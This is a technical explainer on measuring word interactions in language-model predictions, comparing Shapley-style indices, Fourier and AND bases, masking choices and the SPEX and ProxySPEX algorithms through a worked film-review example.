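Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates effects. Suppose each of three features adds 1 to a score, and all three together add a further c. They expect the three pairs to share c equally. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair c/3, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. The inflation grows with the number of features in the interaction. If an effect depends on ten words all being present, the Shapley interaction indices of the 45 pairs add up to five times that effect.

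Their second example is a majority vote, where the score is 1 if at least half of the members are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair, although no member can achieve anything alone. In a vote with three members, two members need each other when the third is absent, which gives an interaction of +1. When the third is present, either one is enough, which gives −1. The index correctly averages these values to zero, but the average hides both effects. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each of the three pairs 1/3.

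*Faith-Shap* gives a counterexample to the Shapley–Taylor index. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. When two or more take part, the payoff is 1 per person minus a small amount p per pair for poor cooperation. One would expect individual scores near 1 and pair scores near −p. With p = 0.1, second-order Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every individual 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, and every pair +0.1, as though people worked better together. With p = 0.2, the whole group's payoff is zero, and so are all the Shapley–Taylor scores.

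The example is persuasive if the purpose is to predict the payoff of groups of many sizes, but less so if the purpose is to describe what happens as people join a group that starts empty, where an individual score of 0 is correct. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap both satisfy the four axioms, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other.

We can at least compare the measures directly by how well they predict the model's scores. A simple function fitted to a model's scores on masked inputs is called a *surrogate*, and its *faithfulness*, or R², is the share of the variance in those scores over random masks that it reproduces. Each second-order list for the film review becomes a surrogate if we add up the effects of the words and pairs present. The Shapley–Taylor list reproduces 66% of the variance and the Faith-Shap list 83%. The plain AND effects of order 1 and 2 do slightly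 worse than a constant, because they predict −1 for the full review when the model's score is +2.

The highest possible figure for words and pairs is 87%. Faith-Shap falls short of it because it gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly full inputs. *Faith-Banzhaf*, a variant from the same paper, weights all masks equally and reaches 87%. This is equivalent to keeping only the Fourier coefficients up to the maximum order and converting them into AND effects.

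Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap can differ greatly in how well they fit real models. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues fitted second-order versions of both to a sentiment model, using reviews of 32 to 63 words. Faith-Banzhaf had an R² of 0.90 and Faith-Shap 0.82. For a Llama model answering questions from 8 to 15 sentences of text, the figures were 0.63 and −19.14. A negative R² means that the surrogate predicts worse than a constant. The comparison favours Faith-Banzhaf because it maximises R² over random masks, and errors in estimating the indices also affect the results. Even so, an index with attractive axioms can predict the model's output very poorly on most masked inputs.

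A single index can still be informative when the pattern is strong. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculated Shapley–Taylor scores for 100 inputs to a sentiment model. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction capturing the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in score. The choice of index matters most when an interaction changes with its context, as it does for "never" and "impress".

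### Why a list can be short in one form and long in another

AND functions and parity functions are two *bases*, or sets of building blocks, for the same scores, and the number of terms a score function needs depends on the basis. A score that is 1 when all n words are present and 0 otherwise has a single nonzero AND effect, equal to 1. In the Fourier formula, only the full input contributes, so F(T) is 2⁻ⁿ or −2⁻ⁿ for every set T, which gives 2ⁿ Fourier terms of equal magnitude.

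The parity function of all n words shows the reverse. It has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, which is 1, but its AND effect for every set of k words is (−2)ᵏ. None of these effects is zero, and their size doubles with each word added to the set. With ten words, the AND effect of the full set is 1,024, although the score stays between −1 and 1.

The film review is closer to the second case. Its score is generally higher when "never" and "fails" are both present or both absent. This is a parity rule, and one Fourier coefficient captures most of it. Double negatives in general behave somewhat like this, because each negation reverses the one before.

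The two bases differ less for low-order interactions. An AND rule for two words needs four Fourier terms, including the constant, and one for five words needs 32. If a researcher allows every set up to a certain order, the two bases can express exactly the same functions. Kang and colleagues still observe that fitting low-order Fourier terms directly usually gives higher faithfulness than the Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf fits. The difference must therefore come from how the methods weight the masks and penalise large terms.

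An OR rule has as many Fourier terms as an AND rule over the same features. Swapping the kept and masked states changes only the signs of the coefficients for odd-sized sets. Butler and colleagues derive a formula that recovers OR effects from the same coefficients.

The number of non-zero terms can also mislead, because small terms may hardly matter. For example, the score that doubles with each of twenty words has no short list of AND effects. All its Fourier coefficients are non-zero too, but they shrink by a factor of three with each order, so the 6,195 coefficients of orders 1 to 4 carry 95% of the variance. A claim that a model has sparse interactions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the basis and the acceptable error.

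### How noise affects the measures

Noise here means the small, unsystematic differences between masked versions that Li and Zhang allow their procedure to remove, not variation between repeated runs. Suppose these differences are independent and have variance σ² in every score.

The AND effect of a set of k units adds and subtracts 2ᵏ scores. If each score has independent noise with variance σ², the effect has noise variance 2ᵏσ², because variances add whether the scores are added or subtracted. The Fourier coefficient adds and subtracts all 2ⁿ scores and then divides by 2ⁿ, so its noise variance is 2ⁿσ²/4ⁿ, or σ²/2ⁿ.

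If an input has ten words and each score has a typical error of 0.05 log-odds, the AND effect of a pair of words has a typical error of 0.1. The AND effect of all ten words has a typical error of 1.6, nearly twice the effect of 0.87 that Lou and colleagues reported for "strong" and "spatial". Every Fourier coefficient has a typical error of about 0.0016.

This contrast is partly due to units, because high-order Fourier coefficients are inherently small. The Banzhaf interaction gives a fairer comparison because it is on the same scale as the AND effect. For a pair among ten words, its typical error is about 0.006, a sixteenth of the AND effect's, because it averages over 256 contexts. Averaging makes low-order interactions much easier to measure, but at order 10 only one context remains, so the two measures and their errors are identical.

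This problem undermined an early attempt to find AND effects in long inputs. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues used a small, carefully chosen set of masks so that each measurement was the sum of a few unknown AND effects. An algorithm could then separate these effects. On artificial functions with up to 1,000 inputs, the method recovered every effect exactly. They also proved that a second version tolerates noise.

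That proof assumes the same amount of noise in every measurement. When the noise is in the model's scores, that assumption fails because each measurement is an alternating sum of scores. A measurement that combines 256 scores has 256 times the noise variance of one that uses a single score. The researchers expected large models to require a more robust method. A year later, *SPEX*, by Kang and colleagues, including several members of the same team, reported that the algorithm fails in practice because the AND basis amplifies noise, and switched to Fourier coefficients.

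They argue that this has no disadvantage for researchers who prefer AND effects, because they can fit a Fourier surrogate first and then convert its coefficients into AND effects with the formula given earlier. The conversion is exact and needs no further runs of the model, but it gives the AND effects of the surrogate, which can differ greatly from those of the model.

In the film review, a surrogate with only the constant and the coefficient for "never" and "fails" reproduces 69% of the variance, but converting it into AND effects gives +3.5 for the pair instead of the true +2. It also gives 0 for all three words together, which have the largest AND effect in the model. Small Fourier terms that hardly affect the average fit can add up to large AND effects, because the conversion multiplies them by 2ᵏ. A surrogate with a high R² is therefore good evidence about Fourier coefficients but much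 weaker evidence about high-order AND effects.

Thies and colleagues make a similar point about surrogates in general and offer a correction. Because the indices are linear, the model's interactions equal the surrogate's interactions plus those of the surrogate's errors. Their method calculates the first part exactly and can estimate the second from the masks already used, though noise limits this estimate too. For Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, with every mask size equally likely, they prove that the variance of the sampling estimate is at most proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks.

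On 32 tabular datasets, the correction made estimates of pairwise interactions more accurate as the number of masks grew. It could make estimates of higher-order interactions worse, even with many masks and a moderate number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units. For longer inputs, researchers often have to choose between a biased estimate from the surrogate and a very noisy correction.

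### Measures based on derivatives

Some methods don't mask words at all. *Integrated Hessians*, from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gradually changes the whole input from a baseline to its real value. For text, this means moving the embeddings of all the words together. Along the way, the method measures how the model's sensitivity to one input changes as another input changes, which is a second derivative. The interaction of inputs i and j is

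(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × the integral, over α and β from 0 to 1, of αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

where f is the model's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and the derivative is taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). The interactions of all pairs, including each input with itself, add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

Janizek and colleagues applied the method to the sentence "this movie was not bad". A DistilBERT model was 98.2% confident that the sentence was positive, and it had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network was 97.6% confident that the sentence was negative, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

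Integrated Hessians covers only pairs, but it scales better than masking every pair separately. It requires access to the model's derivatives, and the network must be smooth. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. These networks are made of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation. Most points along the path from the baseline to the real input are blends of the two embeddings and correspond to no actual text. An Integrated Hessians score therefore measures how the model's output curves between the baseline and the real input, while the other measures compare its outputs on versions of the sentence with words missing.

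## How do the choice of mask, unit and output change the result?

The measures of interaction strength all use a score function v(S), which the researcher defines by choosing a mask, unit and output. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) makes the mask explicit by writing an interaction as a function of the model, the input and a baseline input, so the interaction can't be computed without a baseline.

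### What replaces a missing word

| Mask | What the model receives | What "absent" means |
|---|---|---|
| Special token | a padding, mask or unknown-word token in the gap | a symbol with little meaning stands there |
| Deletion | a shorter text | nobody wrote the word |
| Attention masking | the full text, with attention to the word set to zero | the rest of the text cannot draw on the word |
| Baseline embedding | a fixed or learned vector in the gap | the word has a reference value |
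| Sampling | many texts with different words in the gap, whose scores the researcher averages | the word is unknown |

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over three masks (deletion, attention masking and a mask token), while most interaction studies use only one.

Models that generate text from left to right usually have no token trained to mean "missing", so researchers substitute another token, and the meaning of "absent" varies between models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, write "[MASK]" in their examples, but they insert the unknown-word token for Llama 2 and Mistral, a padding token for Llama 3, and, for many Qwen models, a padding token that also marks the end of text.

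Mask and padding tokens are not equally neutral. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model's output for inputs made entirely of one or the other. With one token, the output was 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding. With 100 tokens, it was 0.07 for mask and 1.12 for padding. Effects measured against padding would include the loss of whatever the padding itself contributes.

Deleting a word requires no filler, but it can change the meaning of the sentence. Without "never", the film review becomes "Her acting fails to impress", which is fluent and negative. Other deletions break the grammar, and *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that this can make a model's answers erratic. One version of its method uses GPT-4o mini to choose neutral words that fit the sentence, so what counts as neutral depends on a second model.

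Sampling replaces the missing words with real ones. The researcher can draw replacements without regard to the remaining words (marginal sampling) or draw ones that fit them (conditional sampling). Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods are equivalent only when the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not.

When a word is masked by swapping in a plausible substitute, the substitute's own meaning can distort the word's measured contribution. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examines the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels negative. In the ranking that Lu treats as correct, "plot" contributes more to that label than any word except "confusing". Conditional sampling produced "practice is fun but brief", with a 0.51 probability of being negative. Replacing "practice" with the original "plot" lowered that probability to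 0.03, so "plot" seemed to count strongly against the label. Lu gives more weight to substitutes that leave the classifier uncertain, which improved the word rankings on several tasks.

Conditional sampling can also create an interaction in a model that has none. In one of Lu's examples, a score adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, in data where the two are always equal. Suppose both are 1. Keeping either one reveals the other, so the score is 2 when one or both are kept and averages 1 when neither is. The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, which comes from the redundancy in the data, since the model only adds. Marginal sampling gives 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.

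### Learning the baseline from the interactions

In their paper on absence states, Ren and colleagues propose choosing the baseline by how it changes the interactions. They argue that masking an input should remove every effect that contains it and create no new ones. Their example is the score w(p − 2)(q − 3) with p = 3 and q = 4. If the baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, masking either input makes the score zero, and the only effect is w for the pair. If both baselines are 1, the constant is 2w and the effects are −4w for p, −3w for q and +6w for the pair. In general, m wrong baselines can split one effect into as many as 2ᵐ.

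They therefore look for the baseline that leaves the fewest strong effects. Counting effects directly is too slow for large inputs. Wrong baselines mostly create spurious low-order effects, so they instead use gradient descent to adjust the baseline, shrinking the changes that single inputs cause when few others are present.

Ren and colleagues tested the search on 100 invented formulas. They defined the true baseline as the value that switches a formula's patterns off, which was always 0 or 1 in these formulas. At least 98% of the learned values were closer to the true baseline than to the other value. The test shows that the search finds simple explanations, but it relies on the assumption that the simplest explanation is the right one.

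Simplicity alone cannot determine which baseline should represent an absent word, because if the baseline is the word itself, masking changes nothing and every effect disappears. Using one baseline for many inputs prevents this, but Ren and colleagues also allow a separate baseline for each input. In one experiment, they started from images of digits with small changes designed to fool the model. The learned baselines moved close to the original images, with the distance falling from 2.33 to 0.43. They present this as evidence that the method can repair an image, but it also means the "absent" state contained nearly the whole picture.

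Choosing a baseline this way weakens any later finding of sparsity, because the search has already selected for a short list of effects. A language model would give the search a lot of freedom, since ten words with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each have 40,960 adjustable values and only 1,024 scores. A fairer test would learn the baseline on some inputs and count the strong effects on others. Studies that fix the mask in advance avoid this problem, although the AND-OR procedure raises a similar one by minimising the total size of the effects.

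### What happens when the mask changes

Ren and colleagues also recalculated the interactions of image models under five masks, using 20 images from each of two datasets. They masked random parts of each image, added up the absolute effects that remained, subtracted the level found in pure noise, and divided by the total for the original image. A low ratio means masking removed most effects and created few new ones.

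| Mask | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline has an advantage here because its training objective is close to the measure, so the other rows are more informative. Of the four conventional masks, the average value was the best for digits and the worst for photographs. A mask that works well on one kind of input may therefore work badly on another.

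*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) tested three baselines on models that classify molecules, using 30 molecules for each baseline. The typical spread of the scores across masked versions was 0.20 with average values, 0.24 with zeros and about 6.5 with ones. The method's estimates of pairwise interactions had a cosine similarity to the exact values of about 0.87 with average values and with zeros, and 0.72 with ones. The estimates and exact values in each comparison used the same baseline, so these similarities reflect how hard the interactions were to estimate, not how well the baselines agree. Neither experiment compares a language model's interactions under two masks, which would be the most direct test of the mask's effect.

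### Inputs unlike anything in training

A common objection to masking is that a prompt full of fillers is unlike anything in the model's training data, so its score may reflect the damage to the text more than the effect of the missing words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such inputs are for two versions of Gemma-2b. They altered important words in film-review sentences and counted a result as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences.

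| Replacement | Instruction-tuned model | Model fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% unusual | 1–2% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Zeroed attention | 63–81% | about 0% |
| Erasure | 20–81% | 0–2% |

The ranges cover three ways of choosing the important words. Qin and colleagues state that replacing words with a special token avoids artifacts from unfamiliar inputs. The first column is evidence against this, especially since the unknown-word token is their first choice of token.

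The model's reaction to damaged input can look like an interaction between words. Suppose the score drops by 1 whenever any words are masked, no matter how many. The AND formula then lowers the constant by 1 and adds 1 to the effect of all the words together, which looks like a rule that needs the whole sentence. If each masked word instead lowers the score by 0.3, each word's individual effect rises by 0.3 and the interactions stay the same.

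The problem also affects some measures more than others. For a pair of words in a ten-word input, the AND effect uses only versions with at least eight words masked, while the OR effect uses versions with at most two masked. Fourier coefficients depend mostly on versions with about half the words masked.

Ren and colleagues reply that an input can look strange to people without producing strange effects in the model. They argue that a mask should be judged by whether it creates new interactions. This is reasonable, but a low likelihood is still a warning sign, and checking for new interactions requires some idea of which ones were present before masking.

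Another response is to train the model on masked inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that this made masked inputs much less out-of-distribution for a BERT model, for every replacement it tested. For models without such training, it recommends attention masking or a mask token. However, retraining produces a different model, whose interactions may differ from the original's.

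Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions, avoid this difficulty. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that they are trained to treat the mask token as "no information at this position". Models that generate text from left to right are not trained to treat padding or a zero embedding that way.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They call the distortion from masking *missingness bias* and measure it by how far masking shifts the overall frequencies of the predicted classes. In one example, masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. Their correction multiplies the model's logits, its raw scores for the possible answers,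 by a fitted matrix and adds a constant to each. It reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions, including for Llama-3.1-8B.

This is less helpful for interactions. Effects are linear in the score, so using one correction for all masks only mixes the interactions of the different logits, and the added constants change only the constant term. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each fraction of features masked, which can change individual interactions. But they fit every correction to reproduce the prediction for the intact input, so the corrections also counteract changes that occur because essential words are missing.

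Fluent replacements are another way to avoid unfamiliar text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained language models to rewrite the important words so that the predicted label would flip. With two of their three rewriting models, under 3% of the rewritten texts were unusual even for the instruction-tuned Gemma. These rewrites are useful for testing explanations, but a word chosen to reverse the label does not represent the absence of the original word.

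### Which pieces count as units

Qin and colleagues describe two ways to keep the number of units small enough for an exact calculation. They select informative words and leave the rest in place as background, or they merge related words into phrases. For multiple-choice questions, they use the words of the question and the options as units and hold the template fixed, including labels such as "Answer:". Changing only the letter case or punctuation of that template can alter the interactions among the question and option words.

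Merging words into one unit can hide the interactions between them, as the invented film review shows. With three separate words, the review has seven AND effects whose absolute values add up to 10. If "never fails" is one unit, the phrase has an effect of −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. "Impress" keeps its +1, and the interaction between the phrase and "impress" is −1 − 1 + 3 = +1. The same model now has only two nonzero effects, both +1, and the highest order has fallen from 3 to 2. Using whole sentences as units hides even more, because any negation inside a sentence becomes part of that sentence's single effect.

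Holding words fixed also changes the effects. If "impress" always stays, the effect of "never" is −1 − 1 = −2, that of "fails" is also −2, and that of the pair is +2 + 3 = +5. In general, when a set B stays in place as background, the reported effect of S is

the sum of I(S ∪ C) over all sets C inside B,

where S ∪ C contains the units of S and C together. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues with 30 words of context and ten chosen units, each reported pair effect is the sum of more than a million effects, whose true orders run from 2 to 22. The reported order counts only the chosen words. An experiment of this kind could find mostly low-order interactions even if the model depended on long combinations.

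### The scale of the output

Effects that add in log-odds generally interact in probability, and even the sign of that interaction can depend on the starting point. Suppose each of two words adds 2 to the log-odds of the next token, whether or not the other word is present:

| Log-odds with neither word | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
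| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

The words seem to duplicate each other in the first row because the probability is approaching its limit of 1, and to reinforce each other in the second because the probability is rising from near 0.

Log-odds can create interactions too. A language model gives every token a logit and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the target token and two competitors all have a logit of 0. One word raises the first competitor's logit by 3, and another word raises the second's by 3. No logit contains an interaction. But the target's log-odds are −0.69 with neither word, −3.05 with either one and −3.69 with both, which gives an interaction of +1.71. The second word lowers the log-odds less because the target has already lost most of its probability to the first competitor.

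Explaining a whole answer also requires choosing how to score it. If an answer has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the answer's log probability is −0.21, its log-odds are 1.45, and the sum of its tokens' log-odds is 4.39. Removing a word from the input changes each score differently, so the three scores generally produce different interactions.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much single-token scores depend on the output scale (logit, probability or log probability). Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's derivatives from a baseline to the real input, to answers to 120 questions. With the explained token held fixed, the rank correlation between prompt-token scores was 0.57 for logit versus log probability, 0.62 for logit versus probability, and 0.47 for log probability versus probability. Nguyen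 did not calculate interactions, but the results show that the choice of scale can change the ranking of even single-token scores.

### Explaining text that the model wrote

When a model writes an answer, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen proposes that every explanation come with an *attribution contract* that states the score, what stays fixed, which output the explanation covers, how the model generates that output, and which features can receive credit.

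In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier words can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict that an adjective comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". The first result explains the prediction of the next word, and the second explains how the prompt influenced that prediction.

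Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for treating the first kind of result as an answer to the second question. In the experiment with 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total absolute score and the question 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When the generated words stayed fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens correlated with the earlier ranking at only 0.63.

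The choice of units also determines which interactions can exist. If the generated words are units, "black" in the prompt can interact with the generated word "chien". If the generated words are held fixed, that interaction becomes part of the effect of "black" alone, as it would with any fixed word. Fixed words can also hide the influence of the prompt. Masking "dog" may make "chien" less likely, but "chien" is still in place when the researcher scores "est" and "noir", so their scores may hardly change.

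Nguyen's rule for a whole answer is to mask parts of the prompt and rescore the original answer. Letting the model write a new answer for each mask would measure something different. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows this rule for models that reason about images. It keeps the generated reasoning fixed, excludes formatting tokens, blurs parts of the image and replaces words in the question with padding. It has two settings, one that alters only the image and one that alters both the image and the question. Only the second could show an interaction between a word in the question and an image region.

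## How can interactions be found among hundreds of words?

An exact calculation for a 100-word text would require running the model on 2¹⁰⁰ masked versions, or about 10³⁰. To avoid this, researchers usually consider only combinations of up to d words, run the model on a manageable number of masked versions, and use regression to estimate one effect for each combination.

The number of possible interactions grows roughly as nᵈ, where n is the number of words in the text and d is the largest number of words allowed in an interaction. A 100-word text has 5,050 single words and pairs, but about 79 million combinations of up to five words. With 30,000 masks, a regression on all 79 million would need a table of more than two trillion entries.

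Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 units, though it depends on the order. In their tests on film reviews, they could run Faith-Banzhaf on reviews of up to 63 words at order 2, 31 words at order 3, and 15 words at order 4. Kim and Lee's Faith-Shap method is up to 280 times faster than their baseline, but it still needs all 2ⁿ scores, so it does not remove the limit on exact calculation.

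Finding interactions in longer inputs requires an assumption about the scores. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes three: only a few interactions matter, each of these involves only a few words, and the smaller combinations inside a strong interaction tend to be strong too. SPEX relies on the first two, and ProxySPEX adds the third. Both work with Fourier coefficients, which are the weights in an expansion of the score into parity functions, one for each set of words.

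### Collapsing many coefficients into a few sums

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients of many sets combine into a few measurable sums. The design works like a panel of switches, each controlling a random half of the words. Flipping a switch masks the kept words it controls and restores the masked ones. A panel with b switches has 2ᵇ settings, and each setting gives one mask.

For the invented film review, suppose one switch controls "never" and "fails" together and another controls "impress". The panel has four settings:

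| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never, fails | 0 |
| impress | +1 |
| never, fails, impress | +2 |

The researcher applies the Fourier formula to these four scores as if the switches were the input units. The result is four sums, each combining the coefficients of two sets. Two sets share a sum if, for every switch, both contain an even number of the words it controls or both contain an odd number. The empty set and "never, fails" meet this condition, so the average of the four scores gives their combined coefficients:

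F(∅) + F(never, fails) = 3/4.

With 100 words and eight switches, there are 256 sums, and each combines 2⁹² coefficients. The sums are useful only if few coefficients are large. If about 100 are large and they fall into the sums at random, each has about a two-in-three chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX uses three panels with different random connections, so about 97% of the large coefficients should be isolated in this way in at least one panel.

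### Identifying the set behind a sum

To find which set is responsible for a sum, SPEX flips the same words in every mask and runs the model again. Flipping a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that word and leaves the others unchanged.

Flipping "never" in the four masks gives the versions "never", "fails", "never, impress" and "fails, impress". All four score −1, so

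F(∅) − F(never, fails) = −1.

Adding the two equations and halving gives F(∅) = −1/8. Subtracting them and halving gives F(never, fails) = 7/8. Both match the values calculated earlier from the full formula. The other sums change as well:

| Sets that share the sum | Original sum | Sum with "never" flipped |
|---|---|---|
| empty set; never, fails | 3/4 | −1 |
| never; fails | −1/4 | 0 |
| impress; never, fails, impress | −3/4 | 0 |
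| never, impress; fails, impress | 1/4 | 0 |

With three words, the eight runs cover every version of the input, so the method saves no runs. In a long text, each sum combines too many coefficients to solve for individually, and SPEX uses changes of sign to identify the set with the largest coefficient. The sum in the top row changes from positive to negative when "never" is flipped, which suggests that its largest coefficient belongs to a set containing "never". Flipping "fails" also changes this sum to −1, while flipping "impress" leaves it at 3/4. The set is therefore "never, fails".

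In the other three rows, two equally large coefficients share a sum. They cancel to zero when "never" is flipped, so the sign gives no information. SPEX needs a different panel to separate them.

Flipping one word at a time would take 100 rounds for a 100-word text, and each round repeats every mask in the panel. SPEX flips groups of words instead. If the set were known to contain just one word, seven groups would be enough. The researcher would number the words in binary and make one group for each digit, containing the words with a 1 in that digit. The seven signs would then give the digits of the word's number. To identify a set of up to t words in a text of n words, about t × log₂ n groups are enough.

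Kang and colleagues take these groups from a *BCH code*, a type of error-correcting code. Such codes add check digits to a message so that a receiver can restore it even if some digits arrive wrong. In SPEX, the set of words is the message and the signs are the check digits. Some signs can be wrong because the many small coefficients in a sum can together push it across zero.

The decoder is certain to find the right set if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. The researchers use t = 5, so a pair can be recovered despite three wrong signs, but recovery of a five-word set is guaranteed only if every sign is right. To tolerate more errors, SPEX also tries reversing the least certain signs, which come from sums close to zero.

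### Removing each coefficient after finding it

Once SPEX has identified a set, it estimates its coefficient by correcting the sign of each measured sum and averaging the results. For "never, fails", the corrected sums are 3/4 and 1, so the estimate is 7/8. The coefficient of the empty set cancels out.

SPEX then subtracts this estimate from every sum that includes the coefficient, in all three panels. Suppose another panel has one switch for "fails" and "impress" and another for "never". In that panel, the coefficients of "never, fails" and "never, impress" add up to 1. Subtracting 7/8 for "never, fails" leaves 1/8, the coefficient of "never, impress". Each subtraction can isolate another coefficient, and SPEX continues until it finds no more. This is a form of *message passing*, because estimates move back and forth between the sums and the coefficients.

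SPEX adapts a 2014 sparse-transform algorithm, which failed on every problem Kang and colleagues considered. Their main addition was the BCH code. They leave a theoretical analysis of the new algorithm to future work, so the evidence that it finds the right interactions is experimental.

### What SPEX costs

The number of model runs is about C × 2ᵇ × t × log n, where C is the number of panels. With C = 3 and t = 5, Kang and colleagues report these totals:

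| Input units | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 467–973 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |

Lengthening the input from 100 words to 900 increases the number of runs by only about a quarter. The number of runs depends mainly on b, which determines how many strong interactions the method can separate. With b = 4, each panel has only 16 sums, so 100 strong interactions would nearly always collide.

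For short inputs, the exact calculation takes fewer model runs. A 12-word sentence needs 4,096, one for each masked version, compared with the 21,504 in the table. Kang and colleagues note that when n and the maximum order are small, it is feasible to list all the low-order Fourier terms and fit them by regression, and that a refined version of SPEX would switch between the two approaches.

After the model runs, the remaining computation grows roughly as s × d × n × log n, where s is the number of strong interactions and d is their maximum order. In the film-review tests, the running time of methods that list every combination rose steeply with review length, but SPEX's did not. SPEX fixes all the masks in advance, so a researcher can run the model on them in parallel, but it cannot use early results to focus later runs on the words that seem to matter.

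SPEX can fail if the scores are not sparse. For example, 6,195 Fourier coefficients account for most of the variance of the score that doubles with each of twenty words. If these were divided among 256 sums, each sum would contain about 24 of them on average, and in many sums no single coefficient would stand out. SPEX with t = 5 is also not guaranteed to recover an interaction among more than five words, however strong it is.

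### Using decision trees as a stand-in for the model

Tens of thousands of runs are affordable for a small classifier but expensive for a large language model. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reduces the number by fitting a cheaper model to the scores. It has four steps:

1. Draw masks at random, with every mask equally likely, and run the language model on each.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to predict the scores from the masks.
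3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Optionally, estimate the sizes of those coefficients again by regression on the original scores. ProxySPEX keeps the new estimates only if they predict better in cross-validation.

A decision tree splits the masks by whether a particular word is kept, then splits each part again using another word, and assigns a predicted score to each final group, or *leaf*. Gradient boosting adds many small trees together, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Butler and colleagues use 500 to 5,000 trees.

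The trees' coefficients follow from the tree structure without further model runs. Suppose a tree for the film review divides the masks by "never" and then by "fails". Each leaf predicts the average of the two scores that reach it:

| | "fails" masked | "fails" kept |
|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | +0.5 | −1 |
| "never" kept | −1 | +1 |

At each division, half the sum of the two branches gives the part that does not depend on the word, and half their difference gives the word's coefficient. The calculation starts at the leaves. With "never" masked, the constant is (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25 and the coefficient of "fails" is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. With "never" kept, the constant is 0 and the coefficient is −1.

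Combining the two branches in the same way gives (0.75 + 1)/2 = 7/8 for the pair, and −1/8 for the constant and for each of the two words. All four match the model's coefficients. The tree cannot provide the model's other four coefficients because it never uses "impress".

A tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ non-zero coefficients, so a large set of trees can have a great many. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients predicted the scores as well as the full set did, both on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned images.

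### The hierarchy that the trees rely on

Trees can find interactions with few masks because they build combinations one word at a time. The fitting algorithm chooses each split for its immediate benefit, so it finds interactions most easily when some of their words also matter alone. Butler and colleagues call interactions *hierarchical* when strong high-order coefficients come with strong lower-order ones.

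To measure this, they ran SPEX on 20 inputs from a film-review task and an image-captioning task until it explained more than 90% of the variance in the scores. They took the sets of words with the k largest coefficients and removed one word at a time from each set. The *direct subset rate* is the average share of the resulting smaller sets that also have one of the k largest coefficients. It was above 80% for every k they report.

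Single words inflate that figure. Removing the word from a single-word set leaves the empty set, which is nearly always on the list if the constant is large, so single words score 100% automatically. A list containing the constant, 50 single words and ten pairs would score 84% even if none of the words in the pairs were also listed individually.

The *staircase rate* is a stricter measure and gives better evidence. It is the share of sets that one can build by adding one word at a time, with the set at each step also on the list. The imaginary list would again score 84%, but the real lists scored nearly 100%. The share of sets with every possible subset on the list was lower and fell somewhat as k grew.

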